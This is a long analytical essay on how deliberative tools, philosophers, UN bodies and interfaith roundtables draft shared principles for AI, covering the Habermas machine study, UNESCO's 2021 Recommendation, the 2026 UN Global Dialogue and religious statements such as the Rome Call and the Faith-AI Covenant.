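The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the popularity of the statements, but it does not by itself favour a compromise. Suppose the hospital puts five people in a group. Three want the chatbot to tell the father the truth, two want it to leave the news to the family, and all five have "ask him how much he wants to know" as their second choice. "Tell the truth" beats each of the others 3 to 2 in a head-to-head vote, so the Schulze method, the voting rule that Tessler and colleagues describe,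 would choose it. The compromise can win only if some members rank it first, which depends on how well the model drafted it.

A designer can change the voting rule, and an earlier version of the system used several, from one that weighted all members equally to one that considered only the person who disagreed most. Those rules compare how strongly people feel, so a participant can gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings prevent that tactic but don't distinguish mild objections from intense ones.

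#### What the British study found

The study took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in just over 56% of comparisons. The machine also took only seconds, compared with minutes for the mediators. It used Chinchilla, a model far weaker than current ones, so a system built today might write better statements.

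The researchers measured participants' positions before and after AI mediation. Groups were less divided afterward, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. Unlike the Global Dialogues, this study meets the basic requirements of a fair test of convergence.

It is less clear why participants' views moved. As in a Delphi study, they may have been persuaded or may only have conformed. Tessler and colleagues also report that the findings held in a demographically representative British sample, where separate groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. Good arguments could explain this, but so could a slant in the model's drafting, since the same model wrote for every group. A slanted briefing could have the same effect in a deliberative poll.

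The participants shared a country, a language and a political system. The questions they considered included the minimum wage and the voting age, on which a British Muslim and a British atheist may easily agree. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who disagree over a patient's duties to his family or God.

### Tests across a deeper divide

The Habermas machine does not seem to have had a comparable test across several countries. The closest evidence comes from a related process with Israelis and Palestinians. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The participants were Jewish Israelis, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank.

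The organisers combined Remesh-style dialogues, a bridging score and language models over several rounds to produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side supported these statements, which is much stronger evidence of agreement between the sides than 84% support overall would be.

The joint text is evidence that Israelis and Palestinians who already worked for peace could agree on wording, though many of them may have agreed with the demands before they began. It shows that a bridging process can produce a statement that people on both sides of a violent conflict approve, and few panels on AI values will face a harder division. It does not show that the process reduced disagreement, or that other Israelis and Palestinians would accept the text.

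*Democratic Policy Development* shows how such a process can link a machine's draft to people's votes. GPT-4 turns the responses with the most support across groups into policy clauses. Each clause then gets a justification score, which is how strongly a response implies the clause multiplied by that response's lowest support in any group. Readers can use the scores to find clauses that sound attractive but go beyond what participants said. A model still estimates how strongly the response implies the clause, so a person should check the important clauses.

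Reading and writing still take participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to reduce this time by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Such a system could consult far more people, but participants would lose the chance to change their own minds. Many people may also not want an AI to represent them. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, and only 9.5% were comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place.

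*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. A panel on AI values that uses an AI mediator could therefore lose some of the critics it most needs to hear from.

### Whether the machine finds only bland agreement

A system that searches for statements everyone will accept may end up with platitudes. The bridging scores don't prevent this, so an organiser has to identify the platitudes. "Patients should be comfortable" might get 95% in both of the hospital's groups, for a product of 0.90, and so beat every statement about what the chatbot should tell patients. Divya Siddarth, the Collective Intelligence Project's director, told TriplePundit that the organisation looks for "surprising agreement" and not platitudes such as "Kids should be happy".

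A vague statement is a different problem from a platitude, because people may accept it while expecting different things from it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness helps a statement win support across groups. They measured it by asking raters whether a text permits or prohibits the conduct in a set of concrete cases. If *x* is the average answer on one case, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the disagreement is:

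*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The ambiguity of the text is the average of *d* over all cases. Suppose 30 raters consider whether "respect the patient's dignity" permits the chatbot to tell the father that he is dying. If they split evenly, *d* is 1. If 27 say that "answer truthfully when asked" permits it, *d* is 0.36. The raters judge what the text means, so a rater can dislike a rule and still find it clear.

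Dong and colleagues applied the measure to four Polis conversations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Vaguer statements did not reliably win more support across the two opinion groups. The researchers then examined the Habermas machine's statements on eight British topics, using groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. As statements became vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed changed little.

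These results count against the simple form of the objection, that such systems succeed by being vague, but they are not conclusive because language models did the rating in all of these tests. In the one comparison with human raters, on 20 policies about speech at American universities, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.48. The study also compares existing statements rather than experimentally varying their wording, so length or topic could explain part of the pattern. Even if the statements are clear, they may still be trivial.

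*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe against the goal of consensus itself. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus in this way. Better drafting would not answer this argument, but the hospital could partly answer it by publishing the strongest remaining objections next to the group statement, so that the system could succeed without eliminating them.

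### What happens to minority views

Tessler and colleagues report that the first group statements, which the machine drafted to win broad approval, gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its numbers would justify, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise.

This is good evidence that the system did not simply write for the majority. Whether giving the minority extra weight is fair depends on the purpose. It may help a group find wording that everyone can accept, but it would be misleading in a summary of what most people think.

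A machine-drafted statement can also give a group's view plenty of space and still misrepresent it. Suppose the father's family writes that a son must carry bad news for his parent because God commands him to honour his father. The machine might write that "some members prefer family involvement for emotional and cultural reasons", which leaves out the divine command. The system's predictions could have the same weakness. It learned from British participants how people with a given opinion rank statements, so it may predict badly for someone whose reasoning was rare among them.

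The hospital could easily test for this by asking the family whether they accept the statement as a whole and, separately, whether they would have put the sentence about their view that way. If they accept the statement but reject its description of their reasons, the hospital has agreement on wording and knows which sentence to rewrite.

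## How a text is worded so that different traditions can sign it

If the father's family accepts the rule for the chatbot but objects to the sentence about their reasons, the drafters can rewrite that sentence or delete it. Deleting it is quicker, and there is a precedent in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters in 1948 left out almost every explanation of why people have rights. Three philosophers and a legal scholar have tried to explain how people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and each explanation requires something different of the people who sign.

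### Rights without a shared reason

In 1947, while the Declaration was still in draft, Jacques Maritain addressed UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in a speech reprinted in *The Range of Reason* (Jacques Maritain Center). He told the delegates that thinkers no longer had even a common language for theory, but that they could still agree "not on common speculative notions, but on common practical notions". A Christian and a rationalist who both believe in democracy would justify it in incompatible ways and go on fighting about the justifications. Maritain, a Catholic, was convinced that only his own justification was sound, but he asked only that nobody impose their justification on others.

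Leaving reasons out of a text works if people already want the same things done. Maritain's Christian and rationalist both start out believing in democracy. The doctor and the family want different things done, so leaving out their reasons would not give them a text they could both sign.

Maritain himself saw another weakness. In *Man and the State* (1951), he wrote that liberals, communists and people of his own school could draw up identical lists of rights and still apply them differently, because each would rank a different value highest. The doctor and the family might both sign a list that includes honesty and care for one's parents, but disagree about which comes first.

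Jacques Maritain's influence on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is easy to overstate. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes his formal part in the drafting as brief. The delegates who drafted it reached conclusions similar to his by arguing over sentences. In a draft of Article 1, human beings were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and some delegates wanted to mention God. The drafters deleted "by nature" without replacing it. Because the passive phrase "are endowed with reason and conscience" names no source, a Christian can take the source to be God and an atheist can take it to be evolution.

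The drafters were more specific about religion, and included the freedom to change one's religion in Article 18. Saudi Arabia objected to this clause and abstained in the final vote, which was 48 to 0 with 8 abstentions. Pakistan, also a Muslim-majority state, voted in favour, and its foreign minister defended the clause as consistent with the Qur'an.

Later UN texts weakened the wording on changing religion. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights protects a freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, and a 1981 declaration on religious intolerance mentions only a freedom "to have" one. A state that punishes people for leaving a religion can accept these versions more easily, but they give less protection to anyone it wants to punish. In 1993, the committee that monitors the covenant decided that "to have or to adopt" includes the right to change religion. Such a committee can restore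 some of the precision that negotiators gave up, but most panels on AI values have no equivalent.

### Rawls and Sunstein

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls describes an overlapping consensus as an agreement meant to survive a shift in power. Suppose a small church supports religious freedom because it fears persecution. If the church still supports it after becoming the majority, the church was part of an overlapping consensus, but if it withdraws its support, the earlier agreement was only a truce.

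A signature doesn't show whether a member wants the rule or accepts it only because their group can't set the rules alone. A convener could ask members privately whether they would still want the rule if their group were strong enough to write the rules alone, although members may not know.

Rawls counted only "reasonable" outlooks, roughly those whose followers will offer others fair terms and keep to them. On a multinational panel, somebody has to decide which groups qualify, and the groups left out may be the ones whose disagreement matters most. Rawls was also writing about the citizens of a democracy. When he turned to relations between societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he settled for a much shorter list of rights.

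Cass Sunstein's 1995 essay on incompletely theorised agreements starts from particular decisions, mainly those of judges. Judges often reach the same verdict even when one believes in maximising welfare and another in inviolable rights, because they rely on precedents and narrow reasons rather than a larger theory. Sunstein advises people who can't agree on something abstract to try something more specific. The doctor and the family might agree, without discussing dignity, that the chatbot should never volunteer a prognosis to a patient who hasn't asked for one.

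Their agreement would not cover the father, because he has asked. Narrow agreements often give little guidance on the next case, and people can also agree on a case because they share the same mistake. Courts can tolerate the lack of guidance because they will still be sitting when the next case arrives. Sunstein's approach therefore suits panels that keep meeting, not ones that meet once and dissolve.

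Sunstein also recognises the opposite pattern, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it covers. He often finds this in constitutions. Most international statements on AI, including the Rome Call that religious leaders have signed, also begin with abstract principles.

### Taylor on the language of rights

Maritain assumed that the shared list would be a list of rights. Charles Taylor questions this in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), a paper for a workshop in Bangkok. He agrees with Rawls that people could share norms of conduct and justify them differently, and he is optimistic about this. But he thinks drafters should separate the legal forms of the Western rights tradition, such as a charter that lets courts strike down laws, from its philosophy, which gives the individual and individual consent a central place. Critics such as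 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, attacked both together as dissolving the community.

Wording a norm as a legal right is less neutral than it sounds. Taylor compares "it is wrong to kill me" with "I have a right to life". The second wording makes the protection mine, so I have a role in enforcing it and can in principle waive it.

"It is wrong to deceive a dying man" binds the doctor whatever the father wants, whereas "A patient has a right to the truth" lets the father choose to leave the news to his children. The family might therefore prefer the rights version, despite its Western origins, if they are confident that he would waive his right. They might also object that someone has to raise the subject of death in order to ask him.

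Taylor is not sure that any word can name the values underlying the norms. Jack Donnelly, a scholar of human rights, proposed "human dignity". The legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma replied that this term too is a favourite of Western philosophy, and preferred the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being. Taylor suspects that Donnelly's term is too tied to one culture and Onuma's too vague. He concludes that this need not matter, since the parties only have to put the norms of conduct into words.

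His approach requires more work than deleting the reasons, because each party has to find reasons for the norm in its own tradition. He expects that both the legal forms and the philosophy will need to change. The approach also requires that nobody be forced to agree. A poor country that signs a text on AI to keep its access to computing power may have agreed to the norm without having any reason for it from its own tradition.

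### Gabriel's application to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this line of thought to AI. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that this doesn't require finding the true moral theory first. He considers three ways to find such principles.

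The first is to look for values that cultures already share, and human rights are the leading candidate. This has the broadest support, but it may give the hospital little more than a ban on cruelty and discrimination.

The second uses another of Rawls's ideas, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles as if they did not know their own position or beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be the father, his daughter or the doctor would probably want the chatbot to ask the father how much he wants to know. The family could reply that God's command is not a personal detail they can set aside for an exercise.

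The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure. This always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on who votes and on the voting rule.

Gabriel also doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical side of alignment and then load whatever values people choose. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of producing the most good overall. A right instead forbids some acts, however much good they would do. Gabriel thought it might be hard to guarantee such limits in a system built to maximise reward.

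A panel's choice of verb can have technical consequences. "Promote religious tolerance" describes something to increase, while "never reveal a user's religion" sets a limit. Since 2020, developers have begun to train language models on written principles, which makes an agreed text easier to use.

### Six drafting devices and their costs

| Device | A version for the hospital | What it leaves open |
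|---|---|---|
| Abstract noun | "The chatbot must respect dignity." | Whether dignity requires telling the father |
| Parallel justifications | "Out of duty to God or respect for persons, the chatbot must not deceive patients." | What to do where the two reasons lead to different exceptions |
| "As appropriate" | "The chatbot should inform patients as appropriate." | Who decides what is appropriate |
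| Deference to national law | "The chatbot should inform patients in accordance with national law." | Everything on which the law is silent, and whether the law is just |
| Optional annex | "Hospitals may adopt Annex B, on direct questions." | What happens in the other hospitals |
| Silence | No sentence about relatives | Whether the family has any say |

Parallel justifications preserve the most precision, because the rule itself can stay exact. They also let the family see their own reason in the text, which would have addressed their complaint about the machine's summary. But the text could be long, since a fair one might need a paragraph for every tradition on the panel.

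Deference to national law is often the most harmful device because it tends to remove protection from the people who need it most, those whose own government is the problem. It can still be right for matters such as the age of consent to treatment, where countries have reasonable grounds to differ. "As appropriate" can also be reasonable, since a hospice and an emergency ward may need to handle the same question differently.

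Putting a disputed commitment in an optional annex keeps its wording precise, but the commitment then covers only the parties that sign the annex. In 1989, the UN added an optional protocol on abolishing the death penalty to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. States that wanted abolition could bind themselves to it, and the others could stay in the covenant without joining the protocol.

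Drafters can also keep the wording as it is and ask signers to commit to less. The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence represents a "majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, and the members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous"). This lets a report make definite recommendations, but readers can't tell which members support which recommendations.

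Leaving out a contentious issue can protect a whole process. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the UN's new AI bodies as seeking consensus on some issues while avoiding others. Their scope explicitly excludes military AI, and the UN might not have been able to set them up otherwise. Chatham House says the drawback is uncertainty about technology with both civilian and military uses.

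Drafters may sometimes give up precision without gaining support. In the Polis conversations that Dong and colleagues studied, vaguer statements did not reliably win more support. But the voters were members of the public, who did not have to answer to anyone for the wording. A diplomat whose government may have to explain its record has much stronger reasons to want an escape clause.

### One principle in two versions

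A nineteen-year-old woman lives with devout parents in a country where leaving the majority religion is a crime. She asks the chatbot on her phone how people leave, and what might happen to her if she did. A panel has been asked for a principle on AI and religious belief, and many governments and religious bodies could sign this one:

"AI systems should respect freedom of religion or belief and the diversity of religious traditions, as appropriate and in accordance with national law."

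This principle would allow the company to answer her fully, citing her freedom of belief, or to refuse out of respect for her community's tradition. It would also allow the company to hand over her messages in accordance with national law if the police asked for them.

A second version would decide her case:

"If an adult asks how to leave a religion, the assistant must answer accurately, including about any danger to that person. It must not press the person to leave or stay. The company must not disclose the question to relatives, religious bodies or governments, even if national law requires it."

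A government that punishes apostasy could hardly sign this. Companies might also refuse, because the last sentence could land their local staff in prison. Some missionary churches and some campaigning atheists would dislike the ban on pressing her. Even this version leaves some cases open, such as a sixteen-year-old girl who asks the same question.

The panel could adopt the first version as its main text and put the second in an optional annex. But the states that adopted the annex would mostly be those where she was already in little danger. The panel would probably do better to vote on each sentence of the second version separately. People who reject the rule on disclosure might still support giving her accurate information about danger, since even parents who want her to stay may want her to know the risks.

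### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is the best example of these devices in a text about AI. UNESCO published successive drafts, so readers can see which words changed.

The member states asked for a text in 2019, and in March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 experts to write it. They had a first draft by May. UNESCO then opened it to the public online and received more than 50,000 comments from over 600 respondents. It also held 11 regional and subregional meetings by video. The experts sent a revised draft to governments in September 2020, and government negotiators went through it in two online sessions in April and June 2021.

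The public and the regional meetings were therefore consulted only once, about halfway through. Governments made the final decisions, and the people who had commented did not get to say whether they accepted the result.

#### What changed between drafts

The most revealing change is in the paragraph on human dignity, which lists characteristics that make no difference to a person's worth. The September 2020 draft included sexual orientation and gender identity in the list. The adopted text omits both. Its list names race, gender, age, language, religion and disability, among others, and ends with "any other grounds".

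Governments can interpret "any other grounds" in the final text to include or exclude gay people, depending on whether they protect or prosecute them. If a company's hiring software learned to reject applicants it inferred to be gay, the draft would clearly have covered those applicants, but under the final text a lawyer would have to argue that they were covered.

The May 2020 draft had no separate chapter on gender, but the experts added one after the consultations, and it survived the negotiations. Under it, states should set aside public money for schemes that promote gender equality in AI. The negotiators thus agreed on specific wording about women and girls in a document that does not mention gender identity.

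The experts first proposed "living in harmony" as one of the main values, then "living in harmony and peace", but states adopted "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Harmony is a central Confucian value, but China's government has also used it as a slogan, which its critics hear as a demand to keep quiet. The adopted wording includes justice, which gives dissidents a basis for objecting that harmony does not.

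A sentence resembling *ubuntu*, a southern African idea of shared humanity, also changed. In the September draft, each person belongs to a greater whole that is diminished when others are diminished, which is close to how Archbishop Desmond Tutu explained ubuntu. In the adopted text, the whole thrives when all its parts can thrive. The new wording keeps the idea that people depend on one another, but a South African reader would probably find it harder to recognise.

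The text mentions religion mainly as a ground on which nobody should suffer discrimination. Its open-ended list of stakeholders names governments, companies, researchers, the media and youth groups, but not religious communities. It doesn't cover whether a machine may give religious advice or lead a prayer, so religious bodies that want an answer have had to look elsewhere.

#### Where the text is specific

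The Recommendation also contains some definite rules. States agreed that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and that people should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, refuse to deal with it, and ask for a human being. The father could use the second rule to ask for a nurse, but it would not settle what the nurse should tell him.

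Other sentences contain qualifiers that allow exceptions. Life-and-death decisions should not pass to AI systems "as a rule", and states should use AI to preserve cultural heritage "where appropriate". States apply the whole text voluntarily and in line with their own constitutional practice, but also in line with international human rights law, which balances the deference to national law.

The text evidently goes beyond platitudes despite universal membership. The states may have accepted the firmer sentences partly because the Recommendation is not binding. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was also not a UNESCO member at the time. The states adopted the text without a roll-call vote, and nobody measured whether the negotiations had brought their views closer.

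### The UN Global Dialogue

In July 2026, governments met in Geneva to exchange views and practices, not to negotiate a declaration. The General Assembly had set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for this purpose by consensus in August 2025. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries. The often-quoted total of 4,200 participants refers to registrations, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000.

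The organisers held plenary sessions on four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. They ended with a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to find connections between the themes. Richardson writes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1* that about 150 speakers from governments and official agencies each had three minutes before the organisers cut the microphone. That is enough time to state a position, but not to find out whether another country would accept a different verb.

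Richardson attended for the G20 Interfaith Forum to make sure religion was represented, and found that speakers usually called it "culture", "heritage" or "human flourishing". These words are easier for a secular state to use, but they leave out that a believer may regard her faith as true, since a heritage is worth preserving whether it is true or not.

The meeting's main document is a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They published the 18-page text on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Because it is a chairs' summary, no state has to sign it, so none can block it, and none has committed itself to anything in it.

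The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". First, AI holds promise for development if people weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity. Second, divides in infrastructure, data and skills persist and need investment. Third, human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". Fourth, nobody can govern AI alone.

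The wording is careful, since a government asked to consider human rights can still decide against them, whereas UNESCO's 2021 text asks states to respect, protect and promote them. As part of the fourth area, the participants also agreed that countries should cooperate "to identify areas of possible convergence".

#### What states left unsettled

The co-chairs' third area is the hardest to reconcile with what governments submitted. EJIL: Talk! finds no mention of human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, or a group of countries promoting cooperation on AI capacity, and concludes that the issue divides states. Japan is a party to the main human rights treaties, however, so its omission is a reason not to read too much into this. Silence in a three-minute speech may only mean that the speaker had other priorities, but it is still weak evidence for convergence.

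In the automatic transcript of the last afternoon, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a panellist with experience of internet governance called international human rights law the common framework that AI governance needs. Russia's deputy minister for digital development told the plenary that his country had trained models on its national values, history and traditions, and offered to help other countries while respecting their "cultural codes". Both speakers could accept that human rights "must be considered", even though they would train very different chatbots.

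Participants also disagreed about priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions, though other counts are far lower. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The co-chairs listed four areas, including capacity, without ranking them, although a ministry with a limited budget would need a ranking.

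None of the four areas names a use of AI that states should prohibit. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups had asked for such red lines, including bans on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and manipulative design. States had already accepted wording against the first two at UNESCO five years earlier, so agreement was probably possible, but the Geneva meeting had no stage at which anyone could propose such wording and ask the others to accept it.

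Tanner and colleagues write that the chairs of the UN's independent scientific panel, whose report opened the meeting, declined to make policy recommendations because doing so would politicise their evidence. This may have made the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it left the policy choices to a meeting whose format did not allow for making them.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also tends to make agreement on substance harder. UNESCO's experience suggests that procedure matters too. Its membership is just as large, but it produced some definite sentences because negotiators had a draft to work from and months to change it.

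The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities. At the close of the Geneva meeting, an outgoing co-chair said that the Dialogue lacks "practical mechanisms" rather than principles, and passed on a challenge to bring specific commitments next time. To get those commitments, the new co-chairs would probably have to circulate draft sentences well before May, including some that a government might refuse.

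## Interfaith roundtables and their joint statements

In 1993, religious leaders worked from a circulated draft to produce their best-known joint text on ethics, the *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic*. The declaration is not about AI, but it raises the question of how much say the signers had in what they signed, and the same question applies to the religious statements on AI since 2020.

### The Global Ethic of 1993

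Hans Küng, a Swiss Catholic theologian, wrote the declaration for the Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith gathering in Chicago. He sent drafts to more than a hundred scholars from different religions and revised the text in response to their comments. It starts from the demand that people treat every human being humanely, and from the Golden Rule. It then sets out commitments to non-violence, a just economic order, truthfulness, and equal rights for men and women. These correspond to bans on killing, stealing, lying and sexual misconduct found in both the Ten Commandments and the basic precepts of Buddhism.

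Küng left God out of the text because Buddhists could not otherwise have signed it. His caution was justified, since Buddhist leaders at the Parliament protested that other speakers kept assuming everyone present believed in God. Küng also avoided questions such as abortion and euthanasia, on which he saw no prospect of agreement.

The leaders who signed had much less influence on the text than the scholars did. In Chicago, some of them objected that the organisers wanted them to sign a finished document. The organisers did not reopen the text but presented it as "an initial declaration", and more than 200 leaders signed. Orthodox Christians had already withdrawn from the Parliament because neo-pagan groups were taking part, so the number of signatures does not reflect their objection.

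The Parliament added a fifth commitment, on care for the Earth, in 2018. Nobody seems to have surveyed the signers before and after the drafting, so there is no evidence that their views converged. The wording also allowed very different practices. A church that ordains only men could sign a commitment to "equal rights and partnership between men and women" if it believed that men and women have equal worth but different callings.

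### Two statements from Rome

Most of the religious traditions that endorse the Rome Call for AI Ethics joined after it was written. According to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies ethical questions in medicine and technology, drafted it with the Italian government before the COVID-19 pandemic. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* dates the first signing to 28 February 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first signers, and Muslim and Jewish leaders joined in January 2023. In July 2024, more than 150 people from 13 countries, including representatives of 11 religious traditions, met in Hiroshima for an event that ended with another signing ceremony.

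According to the Holy See Press Office (2024), the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology told the Hiroshima meeting that the Call "brings diverse religious perspectives together into a shared vision". More accurately, people with diverse perspectives accepted a vision that a Catholic body had already written. The meeting produced an addendum on generative AI, which few people used in 2020, but left the Call's principles unchanged.

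Pope Francis asked the religious leaders in Hiroshima to "show the world that we are united", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024). The request was reasonable for people who support a common cause, but it does not encourage anyone to publish reservations. The organisers do not appear to have recorded any dissent or measured anyone's views. Organisations continue to sign the Rome Call, most recently large companies. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) announced Salesforce's signature in October 2025.

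A second statement, usually called the Joint Statement on AI Ethics, came out of Rome that same month. It is easy to confuse with the first because the National Association of Evangelicals, an American body, also calls it the "Rome Call for AI Ethics". Its five principles are different: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity together with the common good. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Elder Gong Invites Faith and Ethics Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that the American Security Foundation organised the meeting, which ran from 20 to 22 October.

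Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) describes a 10-page working paper that participants issued after two days of dialogue. The organisers presumably arrived with a draft, since two days is very little time to write ten pages from scratch. None of the accounts identifies a sentence that the dialogue changed or a participant who declined to sign.

Supporters describe the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) as multifaith, but a library record lists its authors as Jewish and Christian religious leaders. In a passage quoted by the EPPC (2025), a Washington think tank whose president signed the statement, the text refers to people of faith "who number more than 6 billion worldwide". Christians and Jews together make up well under half of those 6 billion. A reader who saw the number next to the word "multifaith" might think the statement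 speaks for all of them, though it does not claim to.

In May 2026, many of the same people met again in Athens. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, participants reaffirmed the Joint Statement and its five principles, and the association's president, Walter Kim, said the statement had provided a "shared moral vocabulary for the AI age". That seems a fair description, because the participants had agreed on wording.

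The Athens meeting also launched an initiative called Moral Compass, whose three aims are to "convene, train and measure". The initiative wants to measure AI systems against ethical and religious values. It could ask the religious leaders some of the same questions, since it would need to know whether they disagree about how a chatbot should respond before scoring a chatbot's answers.

### A draft with a revision plan

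The G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious views to the G20 group of major economies, planned from the start to take comments. Its draft policy paper of 9 May 2026, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), was to be revised after a meeting at Georgetown University on 26 May, then adapted for the Forum's annual gathering in Salt Lake City in October.

The draft contains more disagreement than either Rome statement because it describes each tradition's concerns separately. Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar, argues that individuals and communities must keep the right to refuse AI. In the section on Orthodox Christianity, the theologian Elizabeta Kitanovic warns that giving machines spiritual or moral authority is a modern form of idolatry. According to the section on Buddhism, some Eastern perspectives welcome robot monks. An Orthodox believer could well see a robot monk as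 an idol, but the draft does not compare the two positions.

Most of these differences do not appear in the recommendations. The recommendations for religious communities are to teach people about AI and develop tests of how accurately it represents their traditions. Those for governments are to protect freedom of religion or belief, set up a task force on children, regulate AI companies and ban autonomous weapons. The recommendations leave out the right to refuse AI and do not address robot clergy.

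Some traditions also had less direct input than others. Richardson acknowledges that not every tradition had a formal statement to draw on. The section on Hindu concerns relies on the declaration from a summit India hosted, and the section on Shinto relies partly on Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese politician. Neither is a bad source, but a Hindu priest or a Shinto shrine keeper might have raised other worries.

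The Georgetown meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity*, Wadsworth (2026) reports that the group welcomed the draft and raised concerns that went beyond it. Participants complained that AI companies had never asked authors for permission to train on their work, and they were sceptical of plans to retrain workers whose jobs disappear. Several also objected strongly to treating AI as if it were alive, and the meeting's summary describes claims of machine consciousness as marketing rather than science.

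The draft does not recommend getting permission from authors, so a reader could check the October version to see whether this comment had any effect. It is harder to tell how widely people held each view. A summary without names can include dissent, but readers cannot tell from it whether the objection to machine consciousness came from every tradition in the room or only some. Participants urged the Forum to reach "well beyond the Abrahamic traditions", so perhaps few people from other traditions were there. Wadsworth mentions no survey before or after the discussion.

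### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant is more ambitious than the other texts. Joanna Shields, the initiative's main partner, told the Associated Press that she wanted companies to abide by a "set of norms or principles" informed by faiths including Christianity, Sikhism and Buddhism. The covenant would be voluntary and have no legal force.

Its convener is the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* says the Alliance dates from 2018 and works with religious leaders on problems such as extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Shields was an executive at Google and Facebook before entering British politics. She now runs Precognition, which advises governments and companies on AI and is the Alliance's partner in the project.

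The first roundtable took place in New York on 30 April 2026, behind closed doors. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* gives the fullest list of participants. OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives (Anthropic also holds its own meetings with religious scholars). The list includes 11 religious bodies, not counting universities and research groups:

- five Christian bodies: the Archdiocese of Newark, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, the United Church of Christ, the World Council of Churches and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints
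- the New York Board of Rabbis
- Masjid Muhammad, a mosque
- the Hindu Temple Society of North America
- the Sikh Coalition
- the Baha'i International Community
- Won Buddhism of Manhattan

This group is broader than the one that wrote the Joint Statement, though most of its members are American organisations. One mosque and one temple can't represent the range of Muslim or Hindu opinion even in New York.

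#### Which meetings have taken place

Published plans for the series differ. The Associated Press mentions Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. IBTimes UK adds Bengaluru, Paris and Singapore. It describes these six further cities as "across six continents", but four are in Asia and none is in Latin America, where a large share of the world's Catholics live. Another list includes Rome and has Shanghai instead of Beijing.

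Al Bayan's Arabic news report of 3 December, *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026), carries the organisers' most recent announcement. It lists the Singapore roundtable as the fourth, after New York, Paris and Kenya.

| Meeting | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 30 April | Held |
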